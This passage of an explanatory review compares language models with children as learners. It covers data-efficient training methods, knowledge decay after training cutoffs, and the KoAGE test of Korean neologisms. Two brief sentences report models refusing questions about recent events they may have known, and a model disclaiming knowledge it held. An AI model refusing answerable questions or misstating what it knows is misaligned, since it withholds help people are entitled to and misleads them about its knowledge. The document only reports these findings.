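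The amount of replay is hard to believe as a literal description of sleep. On a day with eight hours of speech, 25 exposures, the first of them during the day, leave 192 hours to replay at night. A toddler who sleeps for twelve hours would have to replay all of it at 16 times normal speed. The sleep research that Raviv and colleagues cite supports reactivation in general, but not 24 repetitions of a whole day's speech.

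There is also a simpler explanation for the benefit. Training changes a neural network's weights slightly at each step, so a network that starts from random weights needs many steps to learn anything. Raviv and colleagues estimate that their encoder needs about 100,000 steps before its labels become stable. If the other settings stayed the same, a model with 25 exposures had 25 times as many steps as a model with one. The preprint also reports that the model learned faster when its weights changed more often. The failure without replay may therefore be better evidence about this way of training networks than about memory in children.

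Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of steps constant and changing only the timing, for example by comparing nightly replay with the same number of passes in random order. The preprint varies the amount of replay but does not make this comparison. A student project at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute in San Diego tried another form of replay, in which a language model "sleeps" between chunks of text and trains again on the examples it did worst on. The results were mixed, and the models generally did worse than those with ordinary training. Replay is more established as a way to protect old knowledge while a model trains on new text, but that is different from helping it learn more per word.

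### Sixty-one hours of headcam video

Coral's model learns the sounds of words without their meanings, nearly the opposite of an earlier experiment at New York University. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours they used covered about 1 percent of his waking time and included 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

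The model has one network for images and one for words, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the numbers for a video frame more similar to those for the words spoken at that moment and less similar to those for words spoken at other times. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the model gradually links the word to the image. Adults often talk about things that are out of sight, so in many pairs the words don't match the frame, and the model has to learn the link from the pairs that do match.

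Vong and colleagues tested the model much as psychologists test infants. Given a word and four images, it chose the image whose numbers were most similar to the word's. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. One test used 22 concepts and frames from the child's own surroundings. Another used images of 64 kinds of object on a plain white background, which looked quite different from the video.

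| Model | 22 concepts, child's surroundings | 64 objects, white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on images labelled by hand | 81.6% | 90.7% |

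The small amount of video was enough for the model to link words to familiar sights. On images from the child's own surroundings, it scored within about five points of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on vastly more data. But it often failed on unfamiliar images, choosing correctly more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 objects, while CLIP made almost no mistakes. A two-year-old who knows "spoon" from the kitchen, by contrast, can usually point to one in a picture book too.

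The model did best on things that always look much the same, such as cars and cribs. It had more trouble with "toy", which covers many kinds of object, and "hand", because hands look different from different angles. Vong and colleagues estimate that it could learn many of the words from 10 to 100 natural examples each. They also calculate that one manually labelled image was worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech, where the word may come too late or the object may be hidden.

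Critics have mostly asked how far the result generalises. The cognitive scientist Heather Bortfeld points out in an article on the website Portside that it rests on a single child, although children's experiences and surroundings differ greatly. A later study, *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used the full collection of recordings, which has more than 500 hours of video from three children. The sample is still narrow, because all three families spoke English and the main caregiver in each was a psychologist.

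Raviv and colleagues also object that earlier models of this kind depend on sparse recordings and often start with language already divided into words. Vong's model received written transcripts, so it never had to find "ball" in a stream of sound. Coral's model had to do that but did not have to connect the word to anything. This difference may partly explain why Vong's experiment worked with 61 hours of recordings, while Coral's made no progress with about an hour a day for nearly two years. No model has yet done both tasks using a child's own recordings.

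### Which explanations the experiments test

Frank's possible reasons for the human advantage include inherited knowledge, experience through the senses and social interaction. The psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues put more weight on how children learn than on how much they hear. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, summarises their framework, in which children combine signals from several senses and keep creating new chances to learn by crawling towards toys, handling them and pointing at things. The institute adds that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Because the framework draws together existing research, it proposes causes but does not test them directly.

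Both experiments bear on whether children need inherited knowledge to learn language. Neither model had built-in information about English, yet one learned its speech sounds and the other learned what some of its nouns refer to. General learning methods can therefore learn at least this much. But Chomsky's argument for inborn constraints is mainly about grammar, which neither experiment tested. The designers of Coral's model also made it learn sounds before words by holding back the decoder until the encoder was stable, and a child might inherit a similar schedule. If general learning needs more speech than many children hear, inherited knowledge could still account for some of the difference.

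The evidence on grounding, the linking of words to what is seen, heard or done, comes from Vong and colleagues. Their model fell almost to chance when they paired frames and utterances at random, so it had learned from words and sights occurring together. This drop is expected, because random pairs contain no information about which object a word refers to. The result does not show that a learner who can see needs fewer words to learn the rest of a language. That would require comparing the same learner with and without images, and BabyLM's image track has so far shown no such benefit. Coral's model learned thousands of word forms from sound alone, which suggests that grounding matters more for meaning than for recognising words.

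Neither experiment shows whether a learner needs social interaction or active choice of input, because the models train on recordings that a child's interactions and choices helped shape. When a toddler points at a dog and her father says "Yes, a dog!", the recording includes his sentence, and the model trains on it without having pointed at anything. The headcam also records whatever the child turned to look at.

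A proper test needs a learner whose actions affect what it sees and hears next. Raviv and colleagues name this as a future step, and BabyLM's teacher track allowed only a limited version of it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared young children to scientists who learn by experimenting, and she again contrasts children with machines in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave a virtual robot a form of curiosity. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the robot learned language twice as fast and made playful detours and grammatical slips like a toddler's. This is some early evidence that choosing one's own input helps. However, a simulated robot is very different from a child at home, and a doubling of speed would close only a small part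 of a gap of a thousandfold or more.

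## Getting more out of a fixed amount of text

Part of the gap may come from how developers choose to train models. A company that can download almost as much text as it wants has little reason to use less, but computing time is expensive, so developers have looked for the best model they can get from a given amount of computation. Several research groups have now tried the opposite, fixing a small amount of text and using as much computation on it as they like.

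### The Chinchilla scaling law

Developers judge a model's predictions by its loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. If that probability is typically 5 percent, the loss is 3.0, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 20, so the predictions are about as good as a guess among 20 equally likely tokens.

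In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a formula for how loss depends on the size of a model and the amount of text. It takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights in the model and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to many small training runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the formula's three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can fully predict what comes next in a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text.

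Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For a given number of operations, loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per weight. For example, a model with 10 million weights needs 200 million tokens to reach that ratio, and training it takes 1.2 × 10^16 operations. With 100 times as many operations, a developer would get the lowest loss from a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, or 2 billion tokens. Training sets grew as computing budgets increased.

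Many developers go far beyond this ratio because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at about 2,000 tokens per weight. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) adds the price of text to the calculation. The best plan is the same as Chinchilla's when text is free, but shifts towards smaller collections and more epochs as text gets more expensive.

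Models are therefore trained on trillions of tokens partly because text has been plentiful. This may change, since Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples each year. But a larger model can only partly make up for missing text, because increasing the number of parameters, N, doesn't reduce B/D^β, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of text, D.

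### Repeating the same text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model trains on each text only once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended it to several epochs. They found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that further repetition soon added little. Their formula replaces D with an effective amount of text:

effective D = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

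U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 15, four epochs on the same text would be worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and no number of epochs would be worth more than 16.

In this formula, extra epochs can stop helping but never do harm. But in practice, models eventually overfit, learning the details of their training text so closely that they get worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 study left out most of the runs in which this happened.

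Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it rises with more repetition (R), a larger model (N) or less distinct text (U). They then trained the model that each formula gave for 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10^19 operations. Chinchilla's formula, which counts repeated text as new, gave 700 million weights and ten epochs, for a perplexity of 20.4. The 2023 formula gave 950 million weights and seven epochs, for 19.3. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion weights and three epochs, for 17.7.

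### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest loss they could get from 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, with no limit on computation. Ordinary training got no lower than 3.75, even with the best model size and number of epochs.

The first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Training repeatedly reinforces a pattern that appears in many sentences, while the effect of a coincidence in one sentence fades. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2. With this setting, a model with 1.4 billion weights matched the performance that ordinary training would reach with 2.09 times as much text. That model was 140 times the size Chinchilla recommends for this amount of text.

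Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Each model saw the same text but had different random starting weights and a different order of examples. One theory is that ensembles help because a single model tends to rely on one of several useful clues, while separately trained models pick up different ones. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much text would. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

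Using an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every member has to process the prompt. Distillation reduces this computation by training one model to imitate the group. Eight models with 300 million weights each generated new text, and a single new model of that size, trained on this text together with the original, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. When the teacher was a single model, a new model of the same size could also do better than its teacher. Unlike the large teacher models in some BabyLM entries, these teachers had trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so the process used no outside text.

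Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold saving in text when they continued training a Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, outscored one model trained on the full 73 billion, though some of the gain came from better training settings. Because the Llama model had already been through full pretraining, the result is weak evidence about learning a language from scratch.

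### A contest with 100 million tokens

In the NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest run by the research company Q Labs, participants train models on 100 million tokens of web text for as long as they like. The model with the lowest loss on other web text wins. The training text is about 75 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 11 at Frank's rate. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold saving in training text from an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total.

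The largest saving so far in training from scratch comes from *q0*, a June paper by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026). They trained five models for 192 epochs each and saved a copy of each model every two epochs. This gave them 480 copies for the ensemble without training each one separately. Each two-epoch cycle began with large changes to the weights, which moved the model away from its previous solution. The changes then got smaller so that the model could settle into a new one. After the first few cycles, each copy also learned to match the predictions of the copy before it. Finally, they used a small sample of separate text to set how much each copy counted in the average.

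The result was a loss of 2.987. The contest compares this with nanochat, a small standard model trained on increasing amounts of text. Nanochat reached a loss of 3.003 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.967 with 1.4 billion, so it would need about 1.29 billion tokens, or 12.9 times the contest's limit, to reach 2.987. On three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, nanochat would need 16 times the limit to match the average score.

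Much of this saving did not require an ensemble. The contest model, which has 1.8 billion weights, reached 3.365 after four ordinary epochs, about what nanochat reached with 400 million tokens. Better design and repeating the text therefore account for a factor of four. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a baseline that already repeated its text, which helps explain why their savings look smaller.

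Training took a lot of computation. Over 960 epochs, the models processed 96 billion tokens to match a model trained on 1.3 billion. Predictions also take more computation, since each copy in the ensemble has to run. In a smaller version with 128 copies, using only 16 worked almost as well as using all of them.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to divide a computing budget when the amount of text is fixed. With an earlier recipe, the loss fell to 3.35 at 10^19 operations, then rose as the budget grew. Baron and colleagues increased weight decay with model size and the number of epochs, and spent more of the larger budgets on extra ensemble members. Their loss fell below 3.20 at 10^20 operations, which makes perplexity 14 percent lower than the earlier recipe's best.

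By their rule of thumb, with 100 million tokens of text, a second model becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly 7,000 times the computation Chinchilla's ratio implies for this much text, so a developer with plenty of text would almost always do better to use more of it.

### Reusing the same layers

A larger model does more computation on each token, but its extra weights also make it easier to memorise a small text. Recursive transformers add computation without adding weights by sending each token through the same layer many times. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (August 2026), Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser compared recursive transformers with standard models on 10 and 100 million words. They also used a more compact table for converting tokens into numbers, since this table can take up a large share of a small model's weights.

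The gains were small. With 10 million words, the recursive model averaged 45.8 on three tests of grammar, knowledge of concepts and word prediction, compared with 45.1 for the best standard model. With 100 million words, it averaged 63.9 to the standard model's 63.5, with only a third as many weights. Standard models got worse when they were given the same amount of computation through extra epochs, so reusing layers was a better way to use it.

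In a series of tests with 10 million words, scores rose with more passes, up to 16, and then fell slightly. Small changes to a shared layer add up over many passes, which makes training less stable, and each pass requires more computation in both training and use. Mandal and colleagues also reuse layers, sending text through ten of their model's 30 layers five times, so their saving of 12.9 times already includes some of the benefit of doing so.

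### Music and grammars before language

Language models normally start from random weights, while a newborn's brain has a structure shaped by evolution. Some researchers try to give models a head start by first training them on patterns that are not language. In September 2026, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tested several kinds:

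- piano music, written as a sequence of notes and timings
- strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars
- cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to their own state and that of their neighbours
- protein sequences
- random numbers, as a control

The models then trained on English, Dutch and Chinese text from BabyLM. Music, grammars and the simpler cellular automata lowered the loss most. The best of these models matched a model without the extra stage using about 60 percent as many tokens, including the tokens of music or symbols. Their weights also changed less during language training, which suggests that they started closer to a useful solution.

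The lower loss did not reliably improve linguistic ability. Average scores on the BabyLM tests hardly changed, and even the tests of syntax improved by no more than two points. Training first on English Wikipedia worked better, producing the lowest loss and raising test scores by a little over one point. Training first on random numbers also lowered the loss slightly, so some of the benefit may not come from structure.

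An October study supports this suspicion. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which cellular automata had improved perplexity, and found a gain of 5.4 percent. When they then made some of the random starting weights smaller, the ordinary model improved by 9 percent and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared.

Stern and colleagues also compared training on artificial data with repeating the real text. With 100 million tokens of text and a fixed computing budget, extra passes over the text lowered the loss more than any of the artificial data did. When they added the artificial data on top of the normal budget, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but not with a billion. The models also lost their skill at the artificial patterns once language training began. Mixing the patterns in throughout training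 prevented this but did not significantly improve language prediction.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested five artificial tasks with up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and reports more positive results for larger models. But it, too, rejects the idea that the benefit comes from a head start in grammar.

### Comparing the savings with the human gap

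The table converts the measured savings into orders of magnitude, so that 1 means tenfold.

| Method | Saving in text | Orders of magnitude | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music or grammars first (Veitsman and colleagues) | 1.7 times | 0.2 | Same model without the extra stage |
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 0.3 | Tuned training with repetition |
| Ensemble of five models (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times | 0.6 | Tuned training with repetition |
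| 480 saved copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9 times | 1.1 | Nanochat |

These savings overlap, so multiplying them together would be misleading. The largest already combines repetition, weight decay, an ensemble and a form of distillation.

Published estimates put the gap between people and models at three to five orders of magnitude, and it is larger for the newest models. About one of those orders seems to come from the choice to save computation instead of text. If the 12.9-fold saving held at every scale, the ratio of 110,000 between Llama 3.1 and the BabyLM organisers' 100 million words would fall to about 8,500. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that savings stay fairly constant as the amount of text grows, but their experiments stop at 1.6 billion tokens.

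Better training also cannot recover facts that are missing from a small text, and much of what a large model learns consists of such facts. The Slowrun result is still far from matching even an old large model. It matches a small model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. Matching GPT-3 with the contest's 100 million tokens would mean learning as much from 1/3,000 of the text.

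## How models handle text written after their training

Researchers have usually tested language models on text from the same years as the training text. But people also give a model text written after its training cutoff, with new names, new words and old words used in new ways. The model's weights don't change after training, so its predictions should get worse as the text gets newer.

Perplexity can measure this decline. Suppose a model gives the three words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. A single unfamiliar word can raise the perplexity a lot. If the third word is new to the model and gets a probability of 1/1,000, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20.

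### The "Mind the Gap" experiment

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of models with the same design and the same amount of text. In each pair, one model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 new documents, 1,000 from each month of those two years. The researchers needed the up-to-date model for comparison because some months' articles are harder to predict than others, whatever text a model was trained on.

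On a large collection of news, the outdated model had a perplexity of 21.3, which was 16 percent higher than the up-to-date model's 18.4. It was 6 percent higher on a smaller news collection and 8 percent higher on scientific abstracts. The gap grew over the two years in all three collections. It may be largest on the first partly because 35 percent of the up-to-date model's training documents there came from the test years, compared with 6 percent for the smaller news collection and 15 percent for the abstracts.

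Predictions of names and numbers worsened fastest, especially names from politics such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi". Predictions of common nouns worsened more slowly, but these words are so frequent that they largely determined the overall trend. Predictions also worsened more for articles about politics and sport than for articles about lifestyle. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from events, and only part from changes in English itself.

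Lazaridou and colleagues also looked at 287 words that were frequent in the test documents but missing from the training text or at least five times rarer there. Perplexity on these words was 110, five times the overall figure. It was 695 at a word's first mention in a document. At the second mention it fell to 76 if the first was still within the stretch of text the model could use, and was 2,719 if not. The model could therefore copy a new word from earlier in the document without having learned it, although copying a word is easier than understanding it.

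Questions about the news gave a similar result. Given the relevant article, the model answered questions about 2009 articles equally well whether its training data ran to the end of 2008 or the end of 2009. But earlier training cutoffs made it much worse at naming government officials of 2019 from memory.

A model with 60 percent more weights had lower perplexity overall but went out of date at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller up-to-date model was better than the larger outdated one. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the experiment could not show whether a much larger model would avoid going out of date.

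### What studies of newer models find

The decline also appears in recent web text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate small models on single years of text from three web collections, the longest running from 2013 to 2025. They tested each model on every year and compared it with the model trained on that year. Predictions were worse the further the test year was from the training year. They were also worse for years after the training year than for years before it, probably because people keep writing about the past.

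Some of this change comes from how the web collections were made, rather than from changes in the language. For example, Common Crawl, the archive behind all three, started covering many more websites in 2017, which changed the kinds of text in the collections.

For large models, the result depends on the task. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations in newer scientific papers but better on questions about newer news articles. The newest papers are from 2025 and the newest articles from 2020. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) give the Sol version's training cutoff as February 2026 in *KoAGE*, a test of newly coined Korean words. For that version, then, neither trend can be due to text written after its training.

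Whether scores fall after the training cutoff also depends on the form of the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions based on scientific papers from a 26-month period. Scores fell after the cutoff when the models had to fill in missing words, but not when they answered questions that a language model had written about the same papers. A model can sometimes work out an answer from the question itself, so a steady score is weak evidence that it knows the newer material.

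Tests of factual recall show a clearer drop. In *TiEBe* (2025), which tests knowledge of notable events around the world, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for those from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' training cutoffs. More capable models don't necessarily decline less. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, FreshBench, in which newer models scored higher but often declined faster on later material.

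### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

People keep writing about a year long after it ends. An election first appears in news reports, then in encyclopaedia articles, academic papers and memoirs. A model whose training text ends a month after the election is trained on only the first reports. Similarly, in the Korean collections that Kim, Jeon and Lee searched, words up to a year old at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of 6 documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old.

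This is easier to see in models trained only on historical text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. Its predictions of historical chronicles worsen gradually, starting with events before 1840. The court chronicles in its training text stop at 1820, because officials did not compile those for the next reign until 1856. The models in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) also become worse at predicting descriptions of events from around their cutoffs onward, with no sudden jump.

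Another cause is that the web contains many old copies of pages that have since changed. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version.

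The RedPajama model was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it predicted the versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from before 2023. Even the latest editions of web archives include many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies with small differences, such as extra spaces or other citation numbers. Models trained on a collection called the Pile matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia almost exactly, because its makers had included that copy three times. When the duplicates were removed, the version that the models matched best was an earlier one.

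van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated this test on five newer models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The best match was between three and five years before the stated cutoff. They also gave models the opening "In 2022 there", with different years, and checked whether a past-tense verb or a present or future one was more likely to follow. The year at which the tense changed was within about ten months of the cutoff on average. A model can therefore have absorbed recent text well enough to choose the right tense while its version of Wikipedia is years out of date.

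Models also differ in their knowledge of news events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The first drop came almost two years before its stated cutoff of January 2025. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.72 for events up to September 2023 and 0.19 afterwards, although its stated cutoff was ten months later. But xAI's Grok-4 stayed at about 1.7 for events until late 2024, in line with its cutoff, so a long decline is avoidable. Models also refused more questions about recent events, and they may have known some of the answers.

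Users can therefore learn fairly little from a single cutoff date. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that Anthropic gives separate dates for the end of its training data and the end of reliable knowledge. Occasionally a model also contains information about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that produced responses disclaiming any knowledge of events from November 2023 onward. When the prompt gave November 2023 as the cutoff, the model produced information about a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

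### How old a model is at release

Developers need time to train and test a model after they finish collecting text. The table gives the documented cutoffs and release dates that Kim, Jeon and Lee list for six models from 2026.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | March 2026 | July 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 months |
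| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | June 2026 | 5 months |
| Solar Pro 4 (Upstage) | February 2026 | August 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | August 2025 | March 2026 | 7 months |
| EXAONE 4.5 33B (LG) | December 2024 | April 2026 | 16 months |

Most of these models have a much shorter lag than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose lag was 18 months in 2023. The lag then grows while people use the model. By December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 was 11 months past its cutoff. Its training data may also include little slang from the last months before the cutoff.

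### Old words with new meanings

Existing words can also take on new meanings, a change called semantic shift. *From sunblock to softblock* (Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) counts such words as neologisms, along with newly coined words. One of its examples is "transformer", which long meant an electrical device and now also means a type of neural network.

A new meaning of a familiar word may be harder for a model to notice than an unknown word. If a model has never encountered "skibidi", the tokenizer splits it into odd pieces and the model gives it a low probability, which is a reason to ask about the word or look it up. "Let him cook" consists of common words and makes sense as a literal remark about cooking. A model that has learned only the literal meaning can misread the phrase without any sign that it has another one.

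Few studies test this directly, partly because new meanings of existing words are hard to date. Researchers can look for the first recorded use of a new word, but a new meaning usually spreads gradually. Kim, Jeon and Lee left new meanings out of their collection for this reason. They do report a related error with "TACO trade", where TACO stands for "Trump always chickens out". Models could mistake the Korean version of the acronym for the established word spelled the same way.

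In another test, Kim, Jeon and Lee asked models how a word was formed, for example by blending two words or shortening a phrase. Adding the correct definition raised the average score of commercial models by 10.8 points for words from after the cutoff, but only 3.3 points for older words. The researchers suggest that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. However, models may already have learned many of the older definitions, so adding them would help less. The scores with the definitions were also close, at 59 percent for newer words and 57 percent for older ones.

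The tense experiment is clearer evidence that models can keep habits from training despite contrary information in the prompt. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a different current year, the models stated the new year in 94.6 percent of cases but adjusted their verb tenses in only 1.7 percent. A model might similarly repeat a word's new definition correctly but still use the word in its old sense, although this experiment did not test word meanings.

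### Slang and content moderation

Misreading a familiar phrase can matter when a model checks children's messages for bullying. *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang* (Ishita and Mamidi) identifies semantic shift, a change in a word's meaning, as one of three main patterns in the slang of Generation Alpha, children born from 2010 to 2024. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested how well people and models understand this slang. Its lead author, Manisha Mehta, was about to start ninth grade.

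Researchers collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos. Twenty-four children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models then explained what the expressions meant, how their use varied between platforms, and whether they could be harmful. The scores are percentages rounded to whole numbers.

| Group | Meaning | Use on different platforms | Possible harm |
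|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

Models had particular difficulty with phrases that can be friendly or hostile. "Let him cook" can encourage a skilled player or mock a bad one. "You ate that up" is praise, but with "ig" ("I guess") and a skull emoji under someone's selfie it becomes an insult. The models also treated "Is it acoustic" as neutral, although children use it as a taunt that plays on "autistic". A moderation system with these gaps would let some bullying through.

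404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’* attributes the models' unfamiliarity with expressions such as "sigma" to outdated training data. Outdated data is probably part of the explanation, but the study did not compare expressions from before and after each model's cutoff. The adults, who had no cutoff, did about as badly as the models, and parents understood only 31 percent of expressions less than three months old. Belonging to the group that uses a phrase seems to matter at least as much as having recent information.

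The comparison also favoured the children, because their own interpretations helped define the correct answers and they saw screenshots of the platforms, while the models got each expression on its own. The study shows that these four models, all old by now, were poor at judging isolated slang, but it may underestimate how well they would do with a whole conversation.

### Can training on old text entrench old usage?

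In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a model trained on a fixed body of text can preserve the language and attitudes of that text after society has changed. Social movements often change how people talk about groups and events, but a model with an earlier cutoff keeps producing the older wording. Lazaridou and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained before public support for Black Lives Matter grew in 2020 could miss the change in language and produce outdated, biased descriptions.

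The effect could also reinforce itself if people publish a model's output and developers train the next model on it. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the share of AI-written text in two web collections rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They did not test whether this text contains older usage, so this reinforcement is plausible but unproven.

Developers now release retrained models often, with a lag of four to seven months, so no single model's usage has to stay fixed for long. But Lazaridou and colleagues warn that training from scratch is expensive, increasingly so as models grow. Cheaper methods, such as continued training on each new month of web text, have their own problems.

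Newer training data also contains a lot of old text, as the RedPajama model shows. Developers can partly correct for this by giving recent text more weight. A smaller second stage of pretraining moved OLMo 2's change in verb tense from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024. Thomas and colleagues found that training only on the latest five years usually improved predictions of the following year's web text and medical abstracts, but gave no clear advantage on scientific papers from other fields. They recommend using older text less often without discarding it.

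Frequent retraining helps most with usage that quickly becomes common online, and less with language that rarely reaches the training text. Ryskina and colleagues point out that publishers adopt new words later than individuals do, and that historical print is unlikely to reflect the language of marginalised communities. A model trained mainly on edited text could have a recent training cutoff and still miss the way many people now speak.

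## The KoAGE test of newly coined Korean words

Kim, Jeon and Lee designed KoAGE to separate what a model has stored about a new word from what it can infer from a sentence containing it. They also report each model's results separately for words from before and after its training cutoff. Some of the words come from chat messages, video comments and online forums, so the test includes slang that is often missing from edited text.

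Korean speakers coin words in many ways, and shortening is especially easy because Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks. *Gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable each from the words for "suddenly", "atmosphere" and "chilly". *Hokangseu*, a holiday spent at a hotel, joins pieces of "hotel" and *vacance*, from the French word for holiday. A reader who doesn't know such a word has only these fragments from which to work out its meaning.

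### Collecting and dating the words

The collection contains 4,271 neologisms. Of these, 2,954 come from seven books in which Korean linguists catalogue new words. Kim, Jeon and Lee found the other 1,317 with software that searched 12.8 million documents, web search results and YouTube videos.

Very few of the forms the software found in the documents were new words. It looked for common building blocks, such as the ending *-rini* ("novice", from the word for "child"), for phrases such as "the neologism X", and for forms missing from dictionaries. This produced 3.9 million candidates, including many names and typing errors. A classifier ranked them by similarity to known neologisms, and a language model checked the top 2,000 against dated examples of their use. It accepted 386, and 239 remained after the researchers merged their sources. A native speaker who checked 200 of the automatically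 collected words agreed that 95.5 percent were neologisms.

The researchers dated each word by the earliest recorded use they found. Their dates were within a year of the lexicographers' dates for 90 percent of the words they could compare. People may have used some words earlier in places the search didn't reach, so a word dated after a model's cutoff could still have been in its training data. Such errors would raise scores on words dated after the cutoff and make the drop look smaller than it is.

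### Models and tasks

The 21 models have cutoffs from September 2021 to March 2026. Thirteen are proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Korean companies Upstage and Naver. The other eight, from LG and the Chinese company Alibaba, have downloadable weights. Nine models have no published cutoff, so the researchers used the month of release.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, another test of Korean neologisms, list the word *ohaun*, which means exercise as a part of everyday life. It can illustrate KoAGE's three comprehension tasks:

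1. Definition: The model explains in one sentence what *ohaun* means. It gets either the word alone or the word in a real sentence, for example one saying that young people value *ohaun* because it builds self-esteem.
2. Choice: The model gets the sentence with a gap and four options. The wrong ones are another neologism formed in the same way, a candidate that failed the collection checks, and a near-synonym that doesn't fit the sentence.
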